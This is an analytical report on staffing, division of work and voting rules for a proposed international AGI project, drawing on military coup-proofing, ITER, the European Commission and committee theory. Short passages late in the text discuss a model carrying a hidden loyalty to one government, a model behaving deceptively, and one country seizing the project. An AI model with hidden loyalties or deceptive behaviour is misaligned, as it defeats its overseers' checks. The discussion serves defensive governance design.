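Loyalty selection cannot explain the whole collapse. The army had roughly quadrupled in six years, and most recruits had received only three to five weeks of American training. In 2008 more than a quarter of officer posts were empty. Corruption was at least as damaging. An Iraqi captain told Abbas and Trombly that officers bought their commands, and many commanders kept absent soldiers on the payroll and took a share of their wages. Some of this corruption was part of the coup-proofing, since lucrative posts rewarded loyal generals. But a government that had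 chosen its officers strictly on merit would still have had a new, badly trained army in Mosul.

Maliki may even have acted sensibly from his own point of view. The political scientist Erica De Bruin argued that a coup has much more serious consequences for a leader than a military defeat, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes Article on Coup Prevention in Iraq*. But Maliki lost his job because of a military defeat. Although he had won 700,000 personal votes, far more than any rival, another Washington Institute article attributes his fall mainly to the loss of Mosul.

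The founders of a joint AGI project would have a similar incentive to protect themselves too much. Each government could lose its independence if a partner seized the project, whereas all nine would share the setback if staffing rules made the project somewhat worse at research.

### What a smaller pool costs

Selecting for loyalty would do some harm even if rulers did not fear able people, because it shrinks the pool of candidates. If skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that all *n* candidates fall below a given level *x* is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, where Φ(*x*) is the share of the population below that level. This formula gives the expected skill of the best candidate, whom we assume the employer can always identify.

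| Number of candidates | Expected skill of the best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 500 | 3.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If a ruler considers only his own tribe for a command, and so has 25 candidates instead of 100, the expected ability of the best candidate falls by about half a standard deviation. With only 10 candidates, it falls by a full standard deviation. About one person in 160 is as good as the expected best of 100, compared with about one in 16 for the expected best of 10.

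The loss grows with the number of posts to fill. The ten best people out of 100 average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the ten best out of 25 average only about 0.9, because the employer has to take 40 percent of them.

The loss is smaller in a large pool. Halving a pool of 100 lowers the expected ability of the best candidate by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for a pool of 1,000. The loss also shrinks if employers are bad at judging skill. It halves when their assessments have a correlation of only 0.5 with true ability, because they were getting only half the benefit of the larger pool. In some jobs there is no loss, because everyone above a certain standard does the work equally well. That may be true of guarding a data centre, but probably not of directing research.

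These figures assume that the excluded candidates are as good on average as the rest. A ruler who rejects officers because they are talented will do worse than the table shows. An employer whose rules attract new applicants may do better, and it loses nothing if it gains as many good candidates as it excludes.

In a joint AGI project, some posts would have far more qualified candidates than others. Thousands of people could do competent software engineering, so a national target for engineers would probably do little harm. Perhaps a few dozen people in the world have led the training of a frontier model. Reserving that job for a citizen of one of the smaller founding members might leave two or three candidates, or none.

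### Nationality rules in international organisations

The best evidence on such rules comes from the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. When new countries joined the union, the Commission held recruitment competitions open only to their citizens. *Representative Bureaucracy and Specialist Knowledge in the European Commission* (Christensen, van den Bekerom and van der Voet, 2017) compares these with competitions open to citizens of every member state, using the usable records of 187 competitions for administrators held between 1958 and 2015.

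Only 18 percent of the restricted competitions gave weight to educational qualifications beyond the minimum, compared with 62 percent of the open ones. Where the Commission relied on tests alone, specialist knowledge made up 22 percent of the tests in restricted competitions and 31 percent in open ones.

The gap in qualifications arose mostly because the restricted competitions were more often for junior or generalist posts. Once Christensen and colleagues accounted for grade and field, the remaining difference was no longer significant. They suspect the Commission wanted newcomers it could train in its own ways, and thought young generalists would adapt most easily. By contrast, the field of recruitment accounted for only about a tenth of the gap in test content.

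None of this shows that the recruits were less able. Christensen and colleagues studied what the Commission asked for, and they note that officials from the new member states generally seem to have been well educated. Enlargement gave the Commission more people to choose from, and its terms of employment were especially attractive to people from those states. A competition open only to Poles can also set as hard an economics exam as one open to everybody. But an AGI project that reserves a post for a country may come under pressure to lower its standard to fill the post.

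ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a closer match in subject and politics. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and each of the others about 9 percent. Staffing follows a different pattern, with Euratom countries supplying 64 percent of the staff, China 8.9 percent, the United States 3.8 percent and India 2.2 percent, according to ITER Organization (2025).

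ITER evidently does not allocate jobs strictly in proportion to members' payments. ITER Organization (2026) describes gentler ways to address under-representation, including simpler recruitment, better benefits and a wider range of grades to attract people early in their careers. These measures add candidates without excluding any, but they leave the European members with most of the staff. If half of an AGI project's computers were on American soil, the US government might welcome a similar imbalance in its own favor.

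Member governments can influence appointments without a formal quota. Osamu Motojima, a former director-general of ITER, said he had sometimes been unable to choose the most qualified people for key posts regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, who chaired ITER's council, disagreed, saying that Motojima had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. On either account, there was political pressure over who got the top jobs.

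In United Nations agencies, a country tends to gain professional staff after one of its citizens becomes head or deputy head. A cap on each country's share of the staff might therefore protect merit-based hiring by making it harder for a director to favour compatriots.

Mixing nationalities may also cause problems. Eckhard and Parizek (2022), in *Policy Implementation by International Organizations*, surveyed national and international staff and found disagreements between staff groups that might impede their organisations' work. But there is little research on the subject. Badache, in *Diversity Effects in International Public Administrations*, was surprised that specialists in neither diversity nor international bureaucracies had examined the effects of a multinational staff. Her own study relied on perceptions of how well such organisations work, which are a weak guide to whether research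 gets done faster.

### Vetting, and posts closed to some nationalities

Security vetting, which screens out people likely to leak, steal or give in to blackmail, need not lower the skill of a project's staff much. If one candidate in ten fails for reasons unrelated to skill, a pool of 100 becomes 90, and the expected skill of the best candidate falls by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The loss would be larger if clearance took a year, because the strongest candidates have other offers and would be the first to withdraw.

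Selecting staff for allegiance means choosing them by whose side they would take in a dispute. Maliki wanted officers who would side with him. A joint project could hardly want all its staff to side with one member, since a German engineer who would refuse an improper order from Washington helps make the project safe. Its vetters would need a common standard based on conduct, and would have to avoid treating ordinary loyalty to another member, or open disagreement with management, as a security risk. If each government vetted its own citizens by its own rules, the staff might consist of nine groups, each chosen for allegiance to a different government.

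Closing posts to people from certain countries more closely resembles Maliki's purge of the Kurdish officers. American AI laboratories employ many researchers born abroad, including in China and India, neither of which is among the nine proposed founders. Suppose half of the 100 people qualified for ten research posts came from excluded countries. The ten best of the remaining 50 would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the full pool's mean, compared with about 1.7 for the ten best of all 100. If the rule applied to current staff, the project would also lose what they knew about its models, and their colleagues might wonder which nationality would be excluded next.

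A serious argument for barring researchers from rival countries is that a hostile government can threaten their relatives at home. Something like this happened in Mosul. A captain stationed there told Abbas and Trombly that Sunni soldiers were among the first to desert because the Islamic State could easily reach them and their families, and the army did little to protect them. Birthplace can therefore be relevant to risk, but it is a crude guide, since many people born in a rival country have no close family there and a spy can hold any passport. A vetter who looks at each person's circumstances can exclude far fewer people, and the project can employ others without giving them access to the model weights.

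### People who would refuse to work for one government

A joint project might also attract people whom a national one could not. Forethought argues that researchers from other countries may grow more nervous about helping to build AGI if doing so would leave the United States wholly dominant. Some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to work for a government project, but more willing to join an international one and accept its burdensome security rules. Other governments could strengthen the effect by threatening to bar their citizens from AI projects based in the United States.

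If this is right, the joint project could start with a larger pool of candidates than a national project, and moderate staffing rules might leave it no worse off. If a national project had 50 candidates for a post, the best of them would on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A joint project that drew 100 candidates and excluded a quarter of them would still do better on average, because it would have 75 to choose from.

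Forethought offers no data for the claim, and the effect could be small. A project in which the United States holds 52 percent of the votes may not do much to reassure researchers who distrust American power. Others might stay away because of the secrecy, whoever was in charge. The ban on outside frontier training would also bring in people with nowhere else to do the work, but they might have joined a national project with the same monopoly. A survey asking researchers at the leading laboratories which projects they would join, and on what terms, would be a cheap way to find out more.

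### Which rules come closest to the harmful practice

The most dangerous arrangement would be to let each member government fill a fixed set of senior posts with its own nominees and recall them at will. Each government would choose from a small pool and select for allegiance. Recall would also act as a form of rotation, since a minister could withdraw a scientist who had become too independent. Managers would also find it hard to dismiss a bad appointee who had a government's support.

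Iraq's quotas show how easily a rule about representation can turn into selection for loyalty. The constitution called for a balance among the country's communities in the armed forces. Gaub says that ethnic and sectarian quotas are not inherently a problem, and she objects more to the lower entry criteria for Shia candidates, which led Sunni officers to doubt their colleagues' merit. But she also writes that filling every post by quota conflicted with the merit principles an effective army needs. The two claims are consistent if the harm depends on how a quota works. A balanced intake of cadets who have all passed the same exam is much less worrying than a division that answers to a political party.

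An AGI project could set broad national targets for its whole staff, with the same entry standard for everyone and no senior posts reserved by nationality. It would lose little skill, particularly if it paid to recruit in under-represented countries. It could also require people of at least two nationalities on any team with access to the model weights. This rule would exclude almost nobody and would make it harder for citizens of one country to misuse the weights without a foreign colleague noticing.

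## Dividing the organisation into rival or sealed-off parts

A ruler who has chosen his officers for loyalty can also divide them by setting up rival forces or keeping units apart. The governments behind a joint AGI project could do much the same by giving each country its own team, splitting the computers among several countries, or sealing groups of researchers off from one another. How much this would slow the research depends largely on whether the parts could still work together.

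### Troops held back, and units that cannot cooperate

Rival forces take resources from the main army and often stay near the capital in wartime. Powell (2014) gives Zaire as an example in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*.

Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, first tried to build a professional army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. After the high command resisted his choice of prime minister, he purged the army and created a string of special brigades, guards and intelligence services, often with identical duties. He kept his protective units in the capital while invaders fought in Shaba province in the 1970s, and again in the 1990s, when rebels marched across the country and overthrew him.

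Barriers between units do a different kind of damage by preventing combined operations. The branches of Mobutu's military communicated so badly that his air force bombed his own ground troops shortly before the first Shaba war. Gaddafi kept rotating commanders during the war in Chad, and Libyan officers had to improvise division-level commands in the field. According to Powell, they failed to carry out a single tactical counterattack.

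The cost of a rival force appears in a budget, but the harm done by barriers to communication is harder to see because nobody records the conversations that would have prevented mistakes.

Powell used data from 1962 to 2000 to study which leaders start international disputes. Leaders at greater risk of a coup started more of them, perhaps to distract people at home, but the link was weaker where the ruler had divided his forces. Powell suggests that a divided army is less useful in a foreign dispute, and that a ruler who is safe at home has less need to start one. His data cannot separate these explanations and do not measure how well divided armies fight, so his evidence of military harm comes from the case histories.

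### Iraq before and after 1986

In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Talmadge (2016) gives a more systematic account of what rulers do to their armies, comparing four practices that every army needs some policy on.

| Practice | Army organised to fight | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | By merit; incompetence ends careers | By loyalty; success can end careers |
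| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Rare and limited, especially near the capital |
| Command | Decentralised, with one clear chain | Centralised, with confused or overlapping chains |
| Information | Units and leaders share it | Units cannot share it, and officers hide bad news |

Talmadge disagrees with Quinlivan's view that good military schools help protect rulers. She argues that rulers who fear coups usually restrict training, because skilled troops are better at coups and an exercise is a good excuse for moving weapons into position. In South Vietnam, the American general William Westmoreland called the military academy "a dumping ground for inept officers". If Talmadge is right, measures that both protect a ruler and improve his army are rarer than Quinlivan's cases suggest.

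When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, its army was organised to prevent coups. The defence website War on the Rocks, applying Talmadge's framework, describes Iraq at that time as having many internal security problems and few serious external threats. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its lost territory, and for the next five years the two armies fought mainly on Iraqi soil. In 1986 Iran captured the Faw peninsula, on Iraq's short Gulf coast.

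Saddam Hussein then loosened his controls. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes Iraq's later success to changes in all four practices, which Saddam made because he had come to see the threats to his rule differently. He made them mainly in the Republican Guard, which he expanded from a force that protected the regime into one that could lead offensives. Its units rehearsed their attacks at length. In the first half of 1988 Iraq retook nearly everything it had lost in the previous five years, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire.

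The ruler, the country and the enemy were the same before and after, so culture and type of government cannot explain Iraq's improvement. But other things were different by 1988. Iran was increasingly exhausted, which might explain why Iraq improved when it did. Over the whole war, Iraq imported about $42 billion worth of weapons and Iran about $11 billion. Iraq also used chemical weapons, but it had done so since 1983, so they cannot by themselves explain the timing.

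Iran was also weakening its own army. By one estimate, purges had shrunk the officer corps by as much as 40 percent by the eve of the war. The new government distrusted the regular army it had inherited from the Shah and built up the Revolutionary Guard alongside it. Between 1980 and 1986 the Guard and its militias grew from 75,000 to 350,000, overtaking the regular army, and Iran's leaders never managed to integrate the two. Iraq therefore improved against an opponent that was probably getting worse.

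Talmadge expects a ruler to loosen his controls first in units stationed far from the capital, where they can do him least harm. Saddam instead loosened them first in the force closest to him, presumably because he trusted it most. After the war he tightened his controls again, and Talmadge thinks this helps explain why the army did badly in 1991 and 2003. It can be only part of the explanation, since better training would not have let Iraq defeat the United States and its allies.

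### Two Vietnamese armies

Biddle and Zirkle compared Iraq with North Vietnam, but the two countries differed in many ways besides the fear of coups. Talmadge compared North Vietnam with South Vietnam, a closer match. Both were poor, rural, authoritarian states that had recently been under French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies.

South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their officers. Soldiers attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and plotters overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963. Under Diem, informers from a secret party that supported him were so common on commanders' staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their staffs. Training also suffered, even though the Americans had made it a priority and supplied the means. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of the army's manoeuvre battalions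 did no training at all, and only 4 percent did a month or more.

Diem gave orders directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the general staff. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, also kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. A commander often received orders from several authorities. This left the army both too centralised and too divided, because only the president could coordinate it.

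The founders of a joint AGI project propose to share authority at the top, whereas Diem shared it with nobody. The South Vietnamese case is therefore a poor guide to what happens when several governments must agree, but a better one to what happens when subordinates must refer routine decisions upwards. Diem's officers became passive and stayed that way long after his death. A project board that approved each experiment might make its researchers passive too, however many countries controlled the board.

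South Vietnam's 1st Division was an exception. It was stationed near the northern border, too far from the capital to stage a coup or stop one, and it faced heavy attacks from the North. Thieu gave command of it to Ngo Quang Truong, a capable officer with no interest in politics. Truong chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge considers the division nearly indistinguishable from its North Vietnamese opponents.

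Truong's later career shows how fragile such an exception can be. By March 1975 he commanded all the forces in the northernmost region and was holding off a North Vietnamese offensive. Thieu ordered the Airborne Division back to Saigon, apparently because he feared a coup and had begun to see Truong as a rival. Truong had to move marines to fill the gap. This alarmed civilians, who fled and blocked the roads. The region fell within weeks.

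North Vietnamese units could communicate freely with their neighbours. After battles they discussed what had gone wrong, and the leadership circulated the lessons. But even small units had a political officer who answered to the Communist Party. He looked after morale and indoctrination but usually had no say in combat decisions. Commanders and political officers struggled over that authority in the early 1960s, and the commanders won as the war intensified.

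Close political oversight can therefore coexist with a capable army if the overseers do not give the orders. For an AGI project, this suggests that each member could place observers in every important team, with full access to its work but no authority over its research. The comparison needs some caution, since Hanoi could rely on this system partly because it had so little fear of a coup, and its observers would not have had to stop one.

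Talmadge calls the comparison a first test of plausibility. North Vietnam also had a stronger nationalist appeal and more experience of fighting the French. Her best reply is the 1st Division, which drew on the same public as the rest of the southern army but was organised to fight. However, this is limited evidence because it is only one division and its general was unusually good.

### Whether division prevents coups

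If dividing an army harms it, a ruler needs some protection in return. According to Hamilton College, De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but not less frequent. She used new data on security forces in many countries and studied sixteen coup attempts in detail.

De Bruin's explanation of why rival forces stop coups is important for AI. Plotters might find it hard to coordinate across the forces, or some of the soldiers outside the plot might fight back. In her cases, resistance mattered much more, and twelve of the sixteen attempts failed. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, explains that members of a presidential guard or a militia have good reason to oppose a new regime because they expect it to demote or disband them.

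Restricting communication may therefore provide little of the protection against coups, although it does much of the military damage. Sixteen cases are too few to settle this, and a list of coup attempts leaves out any plots that barriers stopped before an attempt. But if barriers did stop such plots, states with rival forces should have fewer attempts, and De Bruin did not find that they do.

Other researchers have reached different results from De Bruin. Sudduth reviews mixed findings, including a 2012 study in which Powell found some protection from large paramilitary forces but none from a greater number of organisations. In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that between 1975 and 1999, once a ruler had about two equally strong forces, further division made coup attempts more likely. They found no reliable effect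 on whether attempts succeeded, the only effect De Bruin found.

These studies measure different things. Böhmelt and Pilster's turning point is in the effective number of forces, which a small palace guard barely changes. De Bruin looked for any forces outside the military's chain of command, including such a guard, which may well have the motive to resist a coup. Her measure is closer to how the protection is supposed to work, so her result on whether coups succeed deserves somewhat more weight.

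Creating a rival force can also provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. De Bruin found that a coup attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates one, though she acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The increase was significant for popular militias and intelligence services, but not for presidential guards or militarised police. Even a presidential guard does not guarantee safety, since Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana created one and still lost power in a coup.

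When a coup happens, an armed counterweight makes civil war more likely. In the Dominican Republic, a bloodless coup succeeded in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 became a civil war. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that counterbalancing is a risky strategy for rulers.

A joint AGI project could face each of these dangers in some form. A rival team created after the project had become powerful would threaten people who already had something to lose, so founders who want separate teams would do better to set them up at the start. If two sites each had a full copy of the most advanced model and enough computers to run it, an attempt to seize one site might leave two hostile governments with AGI instead of one. That might still be better than a successful seizure. The project could avoid having to choose between these outcomes if one of the sites could shut the model down but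 not run it.

### Dividing forces by task

Some armies are divided for reasons other than a ruler's fear of a coup. India keeps heavy forces to deter Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents, because the two jobs require different training and equipment. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, calls this kind of division "differentiation" and argues that it has the opposite effect to counterbalancing.

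He tested the idea on soldiers and police who joined the opposition during uprisings, using records of 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. His index of differentiation is

2√j + (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where *j* is the number of forces and each *s* is one force's share of the personnel. A single army scores 3. Two equal forces score 3.33, while a split of 90 to 10 scores 3.65. The effective number runs the other way, with 2 for the equal forces and 1.2 for the unequal ones. Dworschak reasons that a small force beside a large one could not fight it and probably exists to do a special job.

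Because the index cannot identify a ruler's motives, he also considered how prone each country was to coups. In a country with very little coup risk and only one force, his model predicts a 76 percent chance of defections in a year of unrest. The chance falls to 14 percent at an index score of 5, which a country with five forces would reach if the largest had about 70 percent of the personnel. Where coup risk is high, countries with more divided forces seem to have more defections, although he is less certain of this.

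The 76 percent is hard to believe, since defections occurred in only 22 percent of the campaign-years with a record. It is an estimate for a country with a coup risk near the bottom of his data. For a country with the median risk, his coefficients imply that the same increase in the index cuts the odds of defection by nearly three-quarters. That effect is still large, though it is somewhat weaker and less certain when India, the most differentiated country in the data, is excluded.

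Tunisia is his main example. Under President Habib Bourguiba, the army was well funded and its three brigades trained together, while separate police forces handled unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. Bourguiba's successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and poor. In 2011 the units that defected were the ones least equipped to deal with the crowds.

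Defection measures loyalty, so Dworschak's results are not direct evidence that differentiated armies fight better, but they do make it doubtful that division is harmful in itself. Bourguiba's brigades were separate organisations that practised together and knew their jobs. An AGI project would also have a practical reason to separate the team that trains models from the team that tests them, since people are bad at finding faults in their own work.

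### What division costs international projects

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, is a closer comparison for a laboratory than an army is, because its members divided the work among themselves for political reasons. They contribute mostly finished parts rather than money, so that each country's industry learns to build a reactor. Europe and South Korea both made sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, and the central organisation has to fit them together.

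Some sections arrived with edges that were the wrong shape for welding, and cracks appeared in the pipes of the reactor's thermal shields. The repairs contributed to a long delay. ITER's management had planned to produce a first plasma in 2025, but in 2024 it proposed to start research operations in 2034. It also moved the first experiments with the real fusion fuel from 2035 to 2039, and estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion.

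Not all of this was due to divided procurement. The pandemic also delayed the work, and a single national contractor can make a bad pipe too. Some of the divided work went well. Europe and Japan split the job of making the giant magnet coils that surround the vessel, and had delivered all of them by the end of 2023. But an organisation that receives parts from its members, and cannot simply choose another supplier, has less power to prevent faults or correct them quickly.

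European combat aircraft have had similar trouble. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter Typhoon on four final assembly lines, one in each country. Italy made the left wing and Spain made the right. The four countries divided the work this way to get jobs and skills in return for their orders, not to save money.

The Future Combat Air System, which France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain later joined, was supposed to be simpler because one company, Dassault of France, would lead on the fighter. Dassault and Airbus, which represents Germany and Spain, have argued for years over who makes decisions, who does which work and how much know-how they must share. The governments missed their end-of-2025 deadline for deciding whether to move on to a flying demonstrator. Naming a leader evidently helps little if the other partners do not accept what that role involves.

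A rule of thumb associated with the defence economist Keith Hartley puts a number on such difficulties. If one country could develop a weapon for a cost *C*, then *n* countries together would pay

total cost = *C* × √*n*

and each equal partner would pay *C*/√*n*. Four partners would spend twice as much in total, but only half as much each.

The arithmetic is right, but the rule is difficult to test because the same countries almost never build the same weapon both jointly and alone. If cooperation caused no duplication, the total cost would stay at *C*. If every partner repeated all the work, it would be *n* times *C*. The square root of *n* times *C* is halfway between these extremes in proportional terms, so the rule looks more like a sensible compromise than a measured law.

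The nearest thing to a test of whether cooperation slowed the Eurofighter Typhoon is the Rafale, which France built alone after leaving the Eurofighter talks in 1985. The Rafale entered service in 2001 and the Typhoon in 2003, so going alone saved France little time. But budget cuts after the Cold War delayed both programmes by years, so the dates alone cannot show how much delay cooperation caused.

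Under the rule, a project with the nine founders in Forethought's plan would cost three times as much as a national project. Nine equal partners would each pay a third of *C*. But the United States would provide 52 percent of the investment, so it would pay 1.56*C*, or 56 percent more than it would pay alone. The other eight would pay an average of 0.18*C* each. If we use the effective-number formula to allow for the partners' unequal shares, they count as only about 3.3 partners. The cost to the United States is then 0.95*C*, almost the same as going alone.

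Even that is probably too pessimistic for AI. Much of the cost of frontier AI is computing, and a chip costs the same whether one government owns it or nine. If computing made up four-fifths of the budget and only the remaining fifth tripled, the total would rise by 40 percent. The rule is more worrying if members insist on using their own suppliers, as they do at ITER.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that duplication can be worth paying for. Its Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, designed by separate collaborations of thousands of scientists, with different magnets and software. In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle at about the same mass, the Higgs boson. Physicists accepted the discovery quickly because an error in one detector was unlikely to appear in the other.

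CERN's two detector teams could still both be wrong. In December 2015 both reported hints of a particle heavier than the Higgs boson, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before more data showed in 2016 that the hints were a coincidence. Having two detectors protects better against a faulty instrument than against chance. CERN could afford both because they share one accelerator, which cost far more than either detector.

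### Which divisions would slow an AGI project

A division is most likely to do harm when each country owns a different part of the same model. One national team might prepare the data, another write the training software and a third adjust the finished system, each protecting its own methods. Governments would have to negotiate every improvement that affected two parts. A member that fell behind would hold up the rest, and the project could not easily replace it. The project would have the problems of ITER's procurement as well as those behind the quarrels over European aircraft.

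Compartments would also hurt the project if they kept research teams from sharing ideas. Eight teams form 28 possible pairs, but if the project seals them into two groups of four, only 12 pairs can still exchange results. Most of the lost exchanges might have been useless, but managers cannot know in advance which ones, particularly in a field where a trick from one experiment often helps in another. Compartments could reduce safety as well as speed. Mobutu's pilots did not know where their own soldiers were, and a team that had seen a model behave deceptively might similarly be unable to warn the people training its successor in another compartment.

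A project can protect its secrets with fewer barriers. Researchers seldom need to copy a model's weights to discuss how it behaves, so the project could limit access to the weights to a few people and let cleared staff talk freely about methods and results. Some compartments would still be justified, such as those around work on biological weapons or the details of the security system. Open discussion also makes leaks to outside rivals more damaging, and on that risk a joint project does have to choose between speed and secrecy.

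Spreading the project's computers across several countries would make it moderately less effective, depending on how it used each site. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange updates constantly, and distance makes this slower and more complicated. If engineers could not spread a run across sites, the largest run in Forethought's plan could use at most the half of the project's computers that are in the United States. Smaller experiments, testing and serving users do not need to be in one place. The project could train each large model at a single site and do the rest elsewhere, losing little as long as that site had enough computers for its largest runs.

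On De Bruin's account, the foreign sites would provide protection only if the people there had both the motive and the means to resist. The other founding governments would have the motive, since they would lose their influence if one country took over. Staff at a site that only answered users' questions could do little to resist, but staff who ran the tests required before any model could be used could do more.

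Separating duties would probably reduce effectiveness less than any of these measures. Different people can train a model, test it and approve its use, and each group can become better at its own job. Each group would have to record its work before handing it over, which takes time but also helps new staff and later investigations. The separation becomes harmful if the testers cannot question the trainers, or if every question between them has to go through a manager.

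The most useful duplication would be two independent testing teams, drawn from different countries and using different methods. Suppose a model has a hidden loyalty to one government and each team has a 70 percent chance of finding it. One team would miss it 30 percent of the time, but if the teams' failures were independent, both would miss it only 9 percent of the time. If they used the same tools and made the same assumptions, the second team might add almost nothing. To stay independent, they should keep their results from each other until both have finished, and then compare everything. The project would have to pay for a second team, but the two could work at the same time, so it would wait only for the slower one.

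## Vetoes, supermajorities and shared keys

Requiring a model to pass tests by two independent teams makes a hidden loyalty less likely to get through, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to hold up a harmless model. If each team wrongly fails one harmless model in ten, together they will stop 19 percent of harmless models. Votes, vetoes and keys shared among several governments have the same drawback. Armies offer little evidence about these arrangements, since a ruler who fears a coup prefers to keep decisions to himself. Committee theory is more useful, as are two cases in which governments shared control of a new technology: the first satellite network and the wartime atomic bomb.

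### What each extra approval does

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes when everyone in it sometimes rejects good projects and accepts bad ones. It compares a hierarchy, in which every level must approve a project, with a polyarchy, in which one person's approval is enough. Suppose each person approves 90 percent of sound projects and 30 percent of unsound ones. A hierarchy of two people would accept 81 percent of the sound projects and 9 percent of the unsound ones. A polyarchy of two would accept 99 percent of the sound projects and 51 percent of the unsound ones.

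In a later paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which all *n* members judge a project and it passes if at least *k* of them approve. If each member approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes is

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. With nine members and the same invented error rates, the formula gives these results:

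| Approvals needed out of nine | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 77% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 39% | 0.002% |

Raising the requirement from five approvals to six stops most of the unsound proposals that were still getting through and almost none of the sound ones. Raising it from six to nine stops nearly all of the few remaining unsound ones but also blocks about 60 percent of the sound ones.

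The best threshold depends on what is at stake, which Sah and Stiglitz express as a single number:

β = (share of unsound proposals × loss from one) / (share of sound proposals × gain from one)

If β is 1 and members make both kinds of mistake equally often, a simple majority is best. The members in the table approve unsound proposals more often than they reject sound ones, so their best rule at β = 1 is six out of nine. The best rule becomes seven once β passes about 2, eight once it passes about 45, and unanimity once it passes about 940. A proposal to publish the weights of a dangerous model might have a β above 940, because nobody can take the weights back. A proposal to try a new training method would have a far lower β, since a failure wastes only some computing time.

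Real votes are not independent, because governments read the same briefings, follow their allies and depend on the same protector. Suppose the nine members always vote as three blocs of three. Unanimity would then pass 73 percent of sound proposals instead of the 39 percent in the table, but the six-of-nine rule would pass 22 percent of unsound proposals instead of 2.5 percent. A project with nine founders may therefore have far fewer than nine independent checks.

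Members may also become careless if they know eight others are reviewing the same proposal. Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rates as fixed for most of their analysis, but they acknowledge that an organisation's structure can change them.

### When members want different things

The members of Sah and Stiglitz's committees share the same goals and disagree only because each has incomplete information. Governments also disagree about what they want, and more information will not remove that disagreement.

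Political scientists analyse this problem with the idea of a veto player. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. According to the publisher's summary of *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart.

Suppose an AGI project tests each model for 10 weeks before release, and every member will accept any change that brings testing closer to the length it prefers. Three members with vetoes prefer 12, 14 and 20 weeks. The first will accept only lengths between 10 and 14 weeks, and the other two will accept any length in that range, so the project can adopt any of them. Adding a fourth member with a veto who prefers 16 weeks doesn't change the range. But if the fourth member prefers 9 weeks, it will accept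 only a reduction while the others will accept only an increase, so the project cannot change the rule.

The number of founders therefore matters less than how much they disagree. The most suitable founders would want similar things from the project day to day, but each would strongly object to another member taking it over. Nine rich democracies fit that description fairly well. Even among them, a government with a veto could hold up a proposal it liked in order to win a concession on something else, such as where to build the next data centre.

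### Who could block what in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan gives the United States 52 percent of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. It reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing, which must have refrained from unauthorised frontier training and from aggression against members. Half of that 10 percent is split equally among these countries and half by population. Governments, companies and individuals can later buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but only governments can vote.

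The plan's main text requires a major decision to have two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

These calculations use Forethought's percentages. If every share carries a vote, a major decision needs 66.7 percent, and the founders together hold 67 percent. They would fall short if they lost any founder with more than a third of a percentage point, unless other countries voted in favour. But if companies buy the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of shares carry votes. A major decision then needs two thirds of those, or 51.3 percent of all shares, and the United States alone holds more than that.

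| Who holds votes | Total votes | Two thirds | Extra votes the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all of the 23 percent | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| Governments buy half of it and companies the rest | 88.5 | 59 | 7 |
| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 51.3 | none |
| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | none |

Before anyone buys later shares, the United States would have a supermajority by itself. The draft treaty counts amendments as major decisions, so in principle it could rewrite the rules before the other investors arrived. This is probably an oversight, and other governments could end the American supermajority by buying slightly more than one percentage point of equity. But until they had bought much more, the United States would need very little help to reach a supermajority.

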